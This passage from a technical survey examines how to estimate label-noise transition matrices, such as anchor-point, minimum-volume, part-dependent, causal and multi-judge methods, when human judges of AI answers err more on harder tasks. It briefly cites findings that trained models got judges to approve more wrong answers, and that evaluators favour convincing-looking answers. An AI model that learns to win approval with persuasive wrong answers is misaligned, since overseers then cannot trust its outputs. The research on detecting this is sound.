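| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.0 | 64.9 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 68.4 | 68.5 |

Correction with the true matrix undoes nearly all of the damage, but estimating the matrix fails on CIFAR-100, where 60% of beavers are labelled "dolphin" and only 40% of dolphins are. The remaining dolphins are labelled "otter". A search for the example most likely to be labelled "dolphin" therefore returns a beaver. The search works only if each label is more common in its own class than in any other. With two classes, this condition is e₊ + e₋ < 1, which the approval example meets at every difficulty and the symmetric example does not.

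The gains were much smaller on Clothing1M, whose million noisy labels arose naturally. Patrini and colleagues estimated T there by comparing 50,000 curated labels with their noisy versions, so the estimate did not depend on anchor points. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on the 50,000 curated labels alone gave 75.2%. One would expect such a small gain from correction if a single matrix described the noise poorly, and the statistical test mentioned earlier rejected the hypothesis that this dataset's noise is independent of the example. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

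### Mixture proportions and irreducibility

Anchor points are a special case of a more general condition from mixture proportion estimation. In this problem, a distribution F is a mixture of two others,

F = (1 − κ)G + κH,

and a statistician who has samples from F and H, but none from G, wants to know κ. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give the example of estimating what share of all comments on a product (F) are positive, using a set of reviews known to be positive (H). Without restrictions on G, κ is not identifiable. If 30% of F comes from H, one can equally well set κ to 20% and count the remaining positive comments as part of G.

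Irreducibility rules this out. G is irreducible with respect to H if G cannot be written as a mixture containing H. In that case, κ is the largest share H can have in a mixture equal to F, which is the lowest value of the density ratio f(x)/h(x).

The anchor-set condition is stronger than irreducibility. It requires a set of examples that H produces with positive probability and G never produces, while irreducibility requires only that examples become arbitrarily rare under G relative to H. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, illustrate this with two normal distributions that have equal variances and different means. Every value is possible under both, so there is no anchor set, but each distribution is irreducible with respect to the other. If the variances differ, irreducibility fails in one direction. *Mixture Proportion Estimation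 via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) took the name "anchor set" from the similar "anchor words" condition and extended the anchor-set condition from sets of examples to functions of them.

To apply this to noisy labels, Blanchard and colleagues write the rejected answers (F) as a mixture of truly wrong answers (G) and approved answers (H). If half of all answers are right and both error rates are 0.05, the density ratio of rejected to approved answers is lowest for answers that are certainly right, and κ is its value there, 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Swapping approved and rejected answers gives a second proportion, and Liu and colleagues prove that knowing the two proportions is equivalent to knowing e₊ and e₋. Both proportions are identifiable if right and wrong answers are mutually irreducible and the share of approved answers that are wrong plus the share of rejected answers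 that are right is less than 1.

Noisy labels cannot show whether irreducibility holds. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any two different distributions of approved and rejected answers, exactly one solution satisfies both conditions, the one that attributes as much as possible to noise. Every set of noisy labels is therefore compatible with the assumption, even when the assumption is false. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) makes the same point about mixtures in general, noting that irreducibility concerns a component that nobody observes.

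When the assumption is false, the usual estimators overstate κ, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues prove that κ is still identifiable given an upper bound on the probability that an example belongs to H, if the bound is exact for some examples. They suggest that such a bound could come from an annotator who is an expert on only some of the examples. A bound that is never exact can still reduce the bias and can't increase it.

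### Estimators that do not need exact anchor points

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* proposes T-revision, which starts from the matrix that the three-step procedure gives, adds a correction term, and trains this term together with the classifier, using the reweighted loss on noisy data. In experiments, the resulting matrices were closer to the true ones. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* that there was no proof that methods of this kind find the right matrix.

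Their own method has such a proof, and the idea behind it is geometric. With three classes, the recorded-label probabilities of any example are a weighted average of the three rows of T, so when plotted they lie inside a triangle whose corners are those rows. Anchor points would lie on the corners. Without them, many triangles enclose the points, and the method searches for the smallest. It trains the network and T together, adding a penalty on the logarithm of T's determinant to shrink the triangle.

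The smallest triangle is the true one if the clean class probabilities are "sufficiently scattered", which doesn't require any example to belong to one class with certainty. With three classes, the probabilities must surround the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle of possible probabilities. The circle touches each side at its midpoint, so every side needs either an example at its midpoint or an example on each half, such as two with class probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0). A second condition excludes rotated triangles that would fit equally well.

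With two classes, however, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the definition requires examples at both ends, which are anchor points. The minimum-volume method therefore still requires anchor points when judges mark answers right or wrong.

The method also needs accurate points, but in practice the points are a network's estimates. *Fundamental Limits of Learning High-dimensional Simplices in Noisy Regimes* (2025) warns that an earlier minimum-volume estimator can become highly inaccurate when noise displaces the points. The paper studies points scattered at random in a simplex (a triangle generalized to any number of dimensions), not label noise, but an estimator that fits the outermost points has the same weakness in both settings.

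*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) uses the fact that label noise makes examples look more alike. With two classes, noise multiplies the difference between any two examples' approval rates by 1 − e₊ − e₋. Among the pairs of matrix and classifier that explain the noisy labels equally well, the method favours the pair whose clean probabilities are furthest apart. Under stated conditions, this is the true pair. Like the minimum-volume method and the solution of Blanchard and colleagues, it attributes as much noise to the labels as the data allow.

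All of these estimators need accurate probabilities for individual examples, which are hard to obtain when examples have many features. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, use groups of examples instead. For each class, they train a scorer on half of the data to separate examples with that recorded label from the rest. From the other half, they select a group of high-scoring examples that meets a minimum size and has as few other labels as possible. The proportions of recorded labels in this group are the estimate of that class's row of T.

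With K classes and m accepted examples, the error in every entry of the row is at most

C(R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ)/m)

with probability 1 − δ. R is the smallest share of other true classes in any group of the required size, and is zero if there are enough anchor points. ε measures how far the accepted group falls short of the best one. With two classes, C is 2/(1 − e₊ − e₋), so the bound weakens as T approaches the loss of rank. Accepting fewer examples reduces R but increases the last term, which with two classes, 500 accepted examples and 95% confidence is about 0.12.

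This is the first guarantee for estimating T from a finite sample, and the gain over anchor points can be very large. The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many accepted examples halve it. The anchor method relies on estimated probabilities, whose worst-case error with 20 features and moderate smoothness shrinks as n^(−1/22), so halving it would take about four million times as much data. In experiments on letters and handwritten digits, the new method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the anchor method's levelled off. De Juan and colleagues still assume class-dependent noise, but they remark that this assumption has worked in practice even where noise may vary between examples.

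### What the estimators find when errors rise with difficulty

Liu and Tao argue that anchor points should be common because examples far from the boundary between two classes almost certainly belong to one of them. People usually find such examples easy too. A plainly wrong answer to a simple question is a good anchor point, and judges will rarely approve it.

The search for anchor points makes this worse because it selects the answers with the lowest and highest approval rates, and when error rates vary, those are the answers on which judges make the fewest errors. In the approval example, the lowest approval rate is 0.05, for wrong answers to the easiest tasks, and the highest is 0.95. Both error rates are therefore estimated at 0.05, although judges approve 35% of wrong answers on average. Using a percentile instead of the minimum and maximum hardly helps, because the 3% of answers with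 the lowest approval rates are wrong answers with d below 0.06, which gives an estimate of 0.086 for e₋.

The newer estimators do no better here, because Liu and Tao's upper bound applies to every method that fits a single matrix to the noisy labels. If judges approve some wrong answer only 5% of the time, no single e₋ above 0.05 fits the data, so even a method that looks for the noisiest matrix consistent with the data cannot give a higher value. If de Juan and colleagues' method accepted the 1% of answers that judges reject most often, it would estimate e₋ at about 0.056, and more data would only make this a more precise estimate of the error rate on easy tasks.

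Now consider a wrong answer to a task with d = 0.9. Judges approve it at a rate of 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.59. Correction with the estimated rates gives

(0.59 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.60,

so the learner concludes that the answer has a 60% chance of being right. Correction with the true rates for this difficulty gives

(0.59 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.59) = 0.

The correction based on easy tasks has almost no effect. In reweighting, it gives approvals of this answer a weight of 1.02 and rejections 0.98, whereas the true rates would give approvals no weight and rejections 2.44. Because the two estimated rates are equal, the cut-off also stays at one half. A learner that accepts or rejects answers therefore makes the same decisions as it would without the correction, and accepts every wrong answer beyond d = 0.75.

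The problem can't be detected from the noisy labels alone, because the estimated matrix fits them perfectly if answers to hard tasks are right more often than answers to easy ones. After correction, the estimated share of right answers rises from 50% on the easiest tasks to 83% on the hardest, although the true share is 50% at every difficulty. Someone who used these figures to track a model's progress would conclude that it does best on the hardest tasks, where judges make the most errors.

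The model fails because it treats the wrong answers that judges approve as typical of all wrong answers. In the approval example, the approved wrong answers have an average difficulty of 0.64, compared with 0.42 for the rejected ones.

### One matrix for two groups

A matrix that describes the average task would be a limited improvement. If someone checks a random sample of answers and finds the true average rates, 0.35 for e₋ and 0.05 for e₊, the corrected probability for the wrong answer at d = 0.9 falls to (0.59 − 0.35)/0.60 = 0.40, so the learner rejects it. But an answer to one of the easiest tasks that has a 60% chance of being right has an approval rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05, which is also 0.59. Its corrected probability is therefore also 0.40, and the learner rejects an answer that is probably right. Any single matrix would give these two answers the same corrected probability, because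 their approval rates are equal.

Liu and colleagues give a general lower bound for this problem. If two groups of examples have matrices T₁ and T₂, and a learner uses one matrix T* for both, then

‖T₁ − T*‖ + ‖T₂ − T*‖ ≥ ‖T₁ − T₂‖ / √2,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the easiest tasks and those at d = 0.9 in the approval example, the matrices differ by 0.54 in both entries of one row, so the distance between them is 0.76 and the bound is 0.54. The bound is looser than it needs to be. By the triangle inequality, the two errors must add up to at least the full distance of 0.76.

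Every matrix on the straight line between T₁ and T₂ has the same total error of 0.76, so the choice of T* only changes how that error is divided between the groups. The average of the two matrices splits it evenly, while the anchor method puts all of it on the hard tasks, where correction matters most. Reducing the total requires knowing which group each example belongs to, or using a matrix that varies from example to example.

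### Could hard tasks supply their own anchors?

If tasks can be sorted into bands by their difficulty for people, searching each band separately for anchor points would seem to solve the problem. In the approval example, the lowest approval rate at d = 0.9 is 0.59, which is exactly the true e₋ for that band. Tasks with a certain answer need not be rare among hard tasks, because a long proof is either valid or not, even if few people can tell.

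But the search uses a classifier's predicted approval rates, which differ between right and wrong answers only if the classifier can distinguish them. If it can't at d = 0.9, it predicts the average, 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.77, for every answer in the band. The search then estimates e₋ as 0.77 and e₊ as 0.23, which sum to 1, so the correction divides by zero. A blind search for hard anchors therefore works only if the classifier has already learned much of what it was supposed to learn from the labels.

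In the symmetric example, the search would also confuse the two classes at d = 0.9, so it would estimate the judges' error rate as 0.41 instead of 0.59.

Both problems disappear if the true class comes from outside the labels. A computer can check a formal proof, and running a program can show that it fails. Developers could give judges such answers without revealing the result, and count how many wrong ones they approve. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) similarly uses a set of trusted labels to handle ordinary label noise, and criticizes the estimator of Patrini and colleagues for relying on strong assumptions. For hard tasks, the trusted answers would have to come from every band of difficulty. Estimating a rate near 0.59 to within five percentage points takes about 370 judgments per band, preferably each of a different answer, since judges tend to make the same errors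 on the same answer.

Execution supplies wrong answers as anchors more reliably than right ones, because one failed test proves a program wrong, but a program can pass a thousand tests and still have a bug. This limitation matters less in the approval example, where the rate that rises is e₋, which can be estimated from wrong answers alone. However, programs that fail a test may have more obvious flaws than programs whose bugs the tests miss, in which case the estimate of e₋ will be too low.

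The anchors also have to resemble the answers that judges will see. Wen and colleagues found that judges approved far more wrong answers to the same questions after the model was trained, so rates measured on an earlier model's answers would have been badly out of date. Collecting fresh anchors from each new model would deal with this but take extra work.

Anchors are much harder to find for fuzzy tasks, where neither proof nor execution can establish the correct answer. Developers could use error rates from checkable tasks of similar difficulty, but people may judge a research argument quite differently from a program, and developers can't use the noisy labels to check whether those rates are right.

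## Transition matrices that vary from example to example

A separate matrix T(x) for each example would avoid the compromises of a single one, but one noisy label per example is not enough to identify it. Estimators therefore need an assumption that links the error rates of different examples to one another or to something else the learner can observe. Most of these assumptions are hard to check against the noisy labels, and on the hardest tasks the estimate often depends more on the assumption than on the data.

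### Error rates built from parts

People seem to recognise objects by their parts, so Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, assume that labelling errors also depend on the parts. Each part j has its own transition matrix Pʲ, and the matrix of an example is a weighted average of these:

T(x) ≈ h₁(x)P¹ + h₂(x)P² + … + h_r(x)Pʳ.

The weights are never negative and sum to 1. They would not be identifiable without a further assumption, which is that the weights that rebuild the example from its parts also rebuild its matrix. The algorithm has five steps:

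1. Train a network on the noisy labels and take its internal representation of every example.
2. Find r parts, and weights for each example, that best rebuild these representations.
3. Find at least r anchor points for each class and read a row of T(x) at each of them.
4. Choose the part matrices that best reproduce those rows.
5. Average the part matrices with each example's own weights.

In case the anchor points are inexact, a learned correction term then adjusts the result, as in T-revision.

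The approval example fits this model exactly. Suppose there are two parts, "easy" and "hard", with weights 1 − d and d. If judges approve wrong answers at a rate of 0.05 for the easy part and 0.65 for the hard part, the weighted average is 0.05(1 − d) + 0.65d = 0.05 + 0.6d. Anchor points at d = 0 and d = 0.5 would be enough to calculate the error rate at d = 1, where the learner has no anchor points. This works only because the true error rate is linear in d.

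Finding suitable anchor points is harder. The usual search selects the incorrect answers with the lowest approval rates, and nearly all of these have d below 0.06. With anchor points at d = 0 and d = 0.06, an error of 0.01 in the approval rate at the second point changes the estimate for the hard part by 0.17. A novel task may also contain a part that none of the anchor points contain, and the method has no matrix for that part.

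### Distilled examples

Another approach is to settle the true class of some examples first. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, assume that e₊(x) + e₋(x) is below 1 everywhere and, to begin with, that developers know an upper bound on each error rate. If an answer is no more likely to be right than wrong, η(x) is at most 1/2, and the two-class formula gives

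η̃(x) ≤ (1 + e₋(x) − e₊(x))/2 ≤ (1 + highest e₋)/2.

Any answer with a higher approval rate is therefore more likely right than wrong. By the same reasoning, an answer with an approval rate below (1 − highest e₊)/2 is more likely wrong. Examples that pass either test are relabelled accordingly and called distilled.

In the approval example, the highest error rates are 0.65 and 0.05, so the thresholds are 0.825 and 0.475. Right answers have an approval rate of 0.95 at every difficulty, so all of them pass. Wrong answers have an approval rate below 0.475 only up to d = 0.71. Beyond that point, the distilled set contains only right answers. Every label in the set is correct, but a classifier trained on it could learn that all answers to hard tasks are right.

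Knowing the exact error rates at each difficulty would not change this, because the lower threshold depends only on e₊, which is constant. A bound that is too low does more damage. If developers used the easy-task rate of 0.05 as their bound on e₋, the upper threshold would fall to 0.525, and wrong answers to tasks with d above 0.79 would enter the set labeled as right.

Cheng and colleagues point out that learning from distilled examples alone is not statistically consistent, because the distilled set never includes the examples between the thresholds. They propose getting trusted labels for a random sample of the remaining examples, then reweighting the training set to match the full population. This would work very well in the approval example, provided someone is able to supply the trusted labels. Everything between the thresholds in that example is a wrong answer to a hard task, so even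 a few trusted labels would reveal the problem.

*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses distilled examples to learn the error rates. It replaces the clean label with the Bayes-optimal label, which is the most probable true class of an example. Unlike the clean label, which can be uncertain even when x is known, the Bayes-optimal label is determined by x, so a learner can infer it for some examples and treat it as known. The method collects these distilled examples and trains a network to predict, from each example and its distilled label, which label the judges recorded. It then freezes the network and uses its matrices for forward correction on the whole dataset.

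On CIFAR-10 with 10% artificial noise, this raised accuracy from 73.5% for ordinary training to 82.2%. A classifier trained only on the distilled images reached 74.6%, so most of the gain came from applying the learned matrices to the other images. At 50% noise, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 60.3%. As noise increased from 10% to 50%, the number of distilled images fell from 27,983 to 8,029 out of 50,000, and the share of them with correct labels fell from 98% to 94%.

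Yang and colleagues set the bound to 0.3 in all experiments to avoid tuning it. In the approval example, this bound would admit a wrong answer to the distilled set, labelled as wrong, only if judges reject it more than 65% of the time, which requires d below 0.5. The network would then learn the correct values of e₋, from 0.05 to 0.35, on the easier half of tasks and receive no wrong answers from the harder half. Yang and colleagues expect the network to generalise if other examples share the patterns that cause errors in the distilled ones. It is unclear whether other examples share those patterns when the noise depends on difficulty.

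### Similar error rates for similar examples

People tend to give similar-looking images the same label, including the same wrong label. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, led by a different Cheng, therefore assume that the closer two examples are, the more similar their transition matrices should be. Their method starts with a short period of ordinary training and then repeats three steps:

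1. Collect distilled examples with the current classifier.
2. Find the seven nearest neighbours of each one in the network's feature space.
3. Train the classifier and a transition network together, with a penalty of ‖T(xᵢ) − T(xⱼ)‖² for neighbours that have the same recorded label.

For neighbours with different recorded labels, the method subtracts the same quantity, which pushes their matrices apart. The justification is that each recorded label comes from only one row of the matrix. Pushing the matrices apart is hard to reconcile with the definition of T(x), since two identical examples must have the same matrix whatever labels the judges recorded.

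On CIFAR-10 with 50% artificial noise, the better of two versions reached 73.8%, compared with 58.9% for ordinary training and 65.9% for forward correction with a single matrix. The paper also argues that smoothness should make T(x) unique given infinite data, but it does not prove this, and smoothness alone is not enough. In the approval example, the anchor-point method mistakenly sets both error rates to 0.05 for every task. This solution fits the noisy labels perfectly and, because it is constant, is smoother than the true T(x). The distilled examples have to rule it out by showing how often judges approve answers that the learner already treats as wrong. Smoothness then lets the learner apply this information to nearby examples.

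### Confidence scores

Judges may know when they are unsure. Berthon and colleagues suppose that every recorded label comes with a confidence score r(x), the probability that this label is correct. For an approved answer, Bayes' rule gives

1 − e₊(x) = r(x) η̃(x)/η(x).

A classifier trained on the noisy labels estimates η̃(x), but the goal is to estimate η(x). The method therefore starts by setting the ratio η̃(x)/η(x) to 1. It then computes the matrices, trains a second classifier for one pass through the data with forward correction, and uses its predictions to update the ratio, repeating these three steps throughout training. The score is informative only about the class that the judge recorded, so the method uses an average rate for every other class.

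The method also assumes that anchor points exist and that an example's features can affect whether its label is wrong, but not which wrong label it gets. The second assumption always holds with two classes, because there is only one wrong label.

Difficulty-dependent noise is not a problem if the scores are accurate. Suppose half of the answers at d = 0.9 in the approval example are right and the learner cannot tell which. Judges approve 77% of the answers, and 62% of those approvals are correct. They reject the other 23%, and 11% of those rejections are mistakes. Adding the right answers in both groups gives 0.77 × 0.62 + 0.23 × 0.11 ≈ 0.50, the true share of right answers.

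Berthon and colleagues also used more relevant noise than most. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), they trained a classifier on a small clean subset and had it label the remaining images. Its mistakes fell on images that were difficult for a machine, though not necessarily for a person. At 45% noise, their method did better than the four alternatives they tested. The confidence scores came from the same classifier, calibrated on clean labels, and people's confidence may be much less accurate.

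The researchers added random errors with a mean of zero to the scores in a simpler artificial dataset, and performance held up well. Overconfidence, however, shifts the scores in one direction, so averaging over many examples does not remove it. On the easiest tasks in the approval example, 95% of approvals are correct when half of the answers are right. A judge who still reports 95% confidence at d = 0.9 overstates the true figure by 33 percentage points. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment became more confident in a model's wrong answers after doing research, so such overconfidence is a realistic concern.

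### Causal models of the data

Unlabelled inputs may also contain information about the true classes. In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider data in which the true label is a cause of the input. In photographs of house numbers, for example, the digit helps determine what the image looks like, along with lighting, font and camera angle. Photographs of the same digit should then form a cluster, which a learner can find without relying on the labels.

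The method trains four networks together. One guesses the class of an image, and another compresses everything else about it into a short list of numbers. A third reconstructs the image from these two outputs, and a fourth predicts the recorded label from the reconstructed image and the guessed class. Because the list is short, the reconstruction is better if the guessed class carries information about the image. To match clusters of images with class names, the method uses co-teaching, in which two copies of a classifier each select examples whose labels look reliable for the other to train on.

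On CIFAR-10 with 50% artificial noise, this method reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for ordinary training and 50.4% for the best alternative. Yao and colleagues leave a proof of identifiability to future work. Their causal assumption seems wrong for judgements of AI answers, where the content of the answer determines whether it is right. Right and wrong answers may not form separate clusters, and a learner might instead group them by task difficulty or subject.

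*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024; a 2025 conference paper) allows for more kinds of data. It divides the input into a noise-resistant component, which determines the true class, and a noise-sensitive component, which influences errors. It proves that a causal version of the transition matrix is identifiable if the learner can recover the noise-sensitive component. Difficulty could be a noise-sensitive component, so in principle the model can describe the approval example.

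However, the matrix in their theorem depends on the true class, which nobody observes. The method estimates the true class through co-teaching, then trains a separate network to find the noise-sensitive component, rewarding that network when the recorded labels become easier to predict. Labels that look reliable come disproportionately from easy tasks, so error rates on hard tasks are again estimated from little data.

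### Neighbours and features in place of extra judges

Three independent and informative judgements of an example are enough to identify its error rates. If only one is available, the labels of similar examples might replace the other two. Liu and colleagues formalise this as 2-nearest-neighbour clusterability, the condition that every example has the same true class as its two nearest neighbours. If the three examples also share the same transition matrix T(x), their recorded labels are equivalent to three judgements of one example.

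How often the condition holds depends on the features used to measure distance. In earlier experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, more than 99% of examples met it when the features came from a network trained on clean labels. When the network was trained on noisy labels, the share was mostly around 80% or higher.

Suppose that neighbours in the approval example share both their true class and their difficulty, and that half of the answers are right at every difficulty. The probability of approval is then 0.65 for one given label, 0.53 for two given labels together, and 0.47 for all three. A learner who fits one matrix to these figures estimates e₋ at 0.26, e₊ at 0.08 and the share of right answers at 60%. The true averages are 0.35, 0.05 and 50%. The estimates are biased, but the one for e₋ is much closer than the anchor-point estimate of 0.05, because the learner uses agreement among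 neighbours at every difficulty instead of only the most clear-cut answers. Fitting a separate matrix to each narrow band of difficulty would remove the bias.

Clusterability is much harder to defend for answers to difficult questions. Two long proofs may differ only by a single sign that makes one of them invalid. If the features don't distinguish right from wrong answers at d = 0.9, the neighbours are effectively random answers from the same band. Judges approve each of them with probability 0.77, and the three labels agree no more often than they would by chance, so their agreement contains no information about the error rates.

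The features of a single example can also serve as extra judges. Liu and colleagues call features disentangled if they are independent of one another given the true class, and require each of them to be informative. With two classes, a feature is informative if its distribution differs between right and wrong answers. Their theorems assume that examples fall into groups within which T(x) is constant:

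- If the learner knows the groups, one noisy label per example and at least K disentangled, informative features identify T(x), where K is the number of classes.
- If the groups are unknown and there are |G| of them, 2|G|K − 1 features are sufficient.

Both results come from a theorem by Kruskal about hidden variables. When answers are either right or wrong, K is 2, so two features are enough if developers can sort tasks into bands within which error rates are equal. If they can't, and there are ten bands, the second theorem requires 2 × 10 × 2 − 1 = 39 features that are independent given both the band and the true class. With known groups, ⌈log₂((K + 2)/2)⌉ features are enough in all but exceptional cases. This reduces the requirement from 100 features to six for 100 classes, but only from two to one for two classes.

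The independence requirement is a bigger obstacle than the number of features. T(x) must be constant within a group, so a judge's label must be independent of the features given the group and the true class. But evaluators of AI answers have relied on length, formality and number of citations. If the features include these, they will correlate with the judges' labels for reasons unrelated to correctness, and the learner may identify convincing-looking answers instead of correct ones.

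Liu and colleagues tested whether better features improve the estimated matrix on CIFAR-10. They used the same estimator with three sets of features: one from a network trained on the noisy labels, and two from networks trained without labels, using SimCLR and IPIRM. They describe the SimCLR features as partly disentangled and the IPIRM features as fully disentangled. The table gives the average error of an entry in the estimated matrix, multiplied by 100. Asymmetric noise is class-dependent.

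| Features | Asymmetric, 30% | Asymmetric, 40% | Instance-dependent, 40% | Instance-dependent, 50% | Instance-dependent, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From noisy labels | 14.51 | 15.2 | 8.39 | 6.91 | 6.18 |
| SimCLR | 4.42 | 4.41 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| IPIRM | 3.73 | 3.74 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 2.37 |

At 30% asymmetric noise, better features reduced the error from 14.51 to 3.73, or from 0.145 to 0.037 per entry. This is a large improvement, given that the average entry of a ten-class matrix is 0.1. It isn't clear how much of it is due to disentanglement, because the estimator relies on clusterability, and better features probably also make nearest neighbours more likely to share a class. The estimator was designed mainly for class-dependent noise, so the results are weak evidence about how well error rates that vary within a class can be estimated.

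### The noise used in the tests

Most of the experiments described above use "instance-dependent" noise, but its error rate does not rise with difficulty. Xia and colleagues draw each image's flip rate at random from a normal distribution centred on the intended average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The image's features determine only which wrong label it is likely to get, so a blurry photograph is no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. With two classes, only one wrong label is possible, so a learner could not distinguish this noise from symmetric noise.

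Yang and colleagues use the same procedure with a cap of 0.6 on the flip rate. Yao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues (2022) also use it. Li and colleagues say that the features determine the probability of an error, but their figures for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 are identical to those of Yao and colleagues, so the noise is presumably the same. In their experiments, removing the noise-sensitive component lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 75.6% on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise and raised it from 92.6% to 92.9% on SVHN. One would expect effects this small if the images carry no information about how likely an error is.

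This noise especially favours methods that learn error rates from distilled examples and apply them elsewhere, because the average rate is the same for every kind of image. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. At a nominal 50% noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 39.4% accuracy in one paper, 51.5% in another and 58.9% in a third.

Clothing1M is more realistic because its label errors arose naturally. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly:

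| Method | Accuracy on Clothing1M |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.9 |
| Part-dependent matrices, as later papers report them | 70.1 to 71.7 |
| Causal model of 2021 | 72.2 |
| Causal model of 2024 | 72.3 |
| Similar matrices for neighbours | 73.3 |
| Bayes-optimal labels | 73.4 |
| Confidence scores derived from curated labels | 73.4 |

Allowing the matrix to vary seems to help, since forward correction with a single matrix stayed just below 70%. But every method in the table did worse than Patrini and colleagues' network trained on the curated labels alone. The networks and training procedures differ, so small gaps mean little. Clothing1M also has no measure of difficulty, and its test images are of the same kind as its training images. The results therefore don't show how well a method estimates error rates on tasks harder than, or unlike, those it learned from.

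### Interpolation and extrapolation

Smoothness limits what the error rate can be between difficulties where it is known. Suppose trusted answers in the approval example show that e₋ is 0.29 at d = 0.4 and 0.41 at d = 0.6. If e₋ changes by at most 0.1 whenever d changes by 0.1, it must lie between 0.31 and 0.39 at d = 0.5. More trusted answers between these difficulties would narrow this range.

Now suppose the rate is known only up to d = 0.5, where it is 0.35. At d = 0.9, the same limit on the slope allows anything from 0 to 0.75. If judges never make fewer errors on harder tasks, the range narrows to 0.35 to 0.75. Liu and Tao's upper bound could lower the top of the range to 0.59, the approval rate of wrong answers at this difficulty, but only if the classifier can identify those answers. Even then, the range is too wide to be much use.

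Two error curves illustrate the remaining uncertainty. Curve A is 0.05 + 0.6d, as in the approval example. Curve B is identical up to d = 0.5 and then stays at 0.35. Judges reject 5% of right answers in both cases.

| d | e₋, curve A | e₋, curve B | Observed approval rate | Share of right answers under A | Share of right answers under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 50% | 50% |
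| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.725 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 50% | 75% |

Both curves are continuous, never decrease and have e₊ + e₋ below 1. They fit every noisy label equally well. If curve A is true, a developer who believes curve B will think a wrong answer at d = 0.9 has a 40% chance of being right. No individual approval rate conflicts with curve B, because each one corresponds to a valid probability.

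The choice between these curves would depend on the estimator, regardless of the true curve. With an easy part and a hard part, part-dependent noise extends the straight line and gives curve A. A penalty on differences between neighbours is smallest if the error rate stops changing, so it favours curve B. A transition network trained on distilled examples could produce either curve, or neither, depending on its architecture and training.

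Novel tasks create the same problem even when they are not especially hard. The simpler version of Cheng and colleagues' (2022) method weights an example's nearest neighbours equally, so an isolated example takes its error rates from examples that may be quite unlike it. In the version that performed better, a neighbour's influence falls with distance, so the smoothness penalty hardly constrains an isolated example.

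With trusted answers from the harder half of tasks, developers could quickly tell which curve is right. Suppose judges review 50 answers at d = 0.9 that developers know to be wrong and that are typical of wrong answers at that difficulty. The judges would approve about 30 of them under curve A and about 18 under curve B.

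## Several judgements of the same example

When nobody can supply trusted answers, developers can still ask several judges to label the same example and measure how often they agree. If the judges err independently and their labels are informative, the pattern of agreement is enough to identify T(x) without anchor points, but both conditions can fail as tasks get harder.

### Why three labels can be enough

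The three-label result of Liu and colleagues depends on a theorem about hidden variables that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. It can be lower than the ordinary rank. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0) have ordinary rank 2 but Kruskal rank 1, because the third is a multiple of the first.

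Suppose that a hidden variable has K possible values, each with positive probability, and that p observations are independent of one another once its value is fixed. For each observation, a matrix Mᵢ lists its distribution under each hidden value, one row per value. All of these matrices are identifiable, up to a renaming of the hidden values, if

Kr(M₁) + … + Kr(M_p) ≥ 2K + p − 1,

where Kr is the Kruskal rank. The probabilities of the hidden values are then identifiable too.

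For noisy labels, the hidden variable is the clean label and the observations are the judges' labels. Liu and colleagues assume that every judge has the same matrix T(x), and they call a label informative if T(x) has full rank. Three informative labels each contribute K to the sum, so the condition becomes 3K ≥ 2K + 2, which holds whenever K ≥ 2.

The probabilities of all combinations of three labels fill a K × K × K array. This array is a sum of K simple pieces, one for each true class. If Kruskal's condition holds, it can be split into such pieces in only one way. With only two labels, the probabilities fill a K × K table, which can usually be split in many ways.

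Liu and colleagues prove with an example that two labels per answer are not enough to determine the judges' error rates or the share of right answers. In one case, 70% of answers are right, and judges reject 20% of right answers (e₊) and approve 20% of wrong ones (e₋). In the other, 80% are right, e₊ is 24.2% and e₋ is 7%. In either case, two judges both approve an answer 46% of the time and both reject it 22% of the time. Adding a third judge makes it possible to tell the cases apart, because all three approve 36.1% of answers in the first case and 34.8% in the second.

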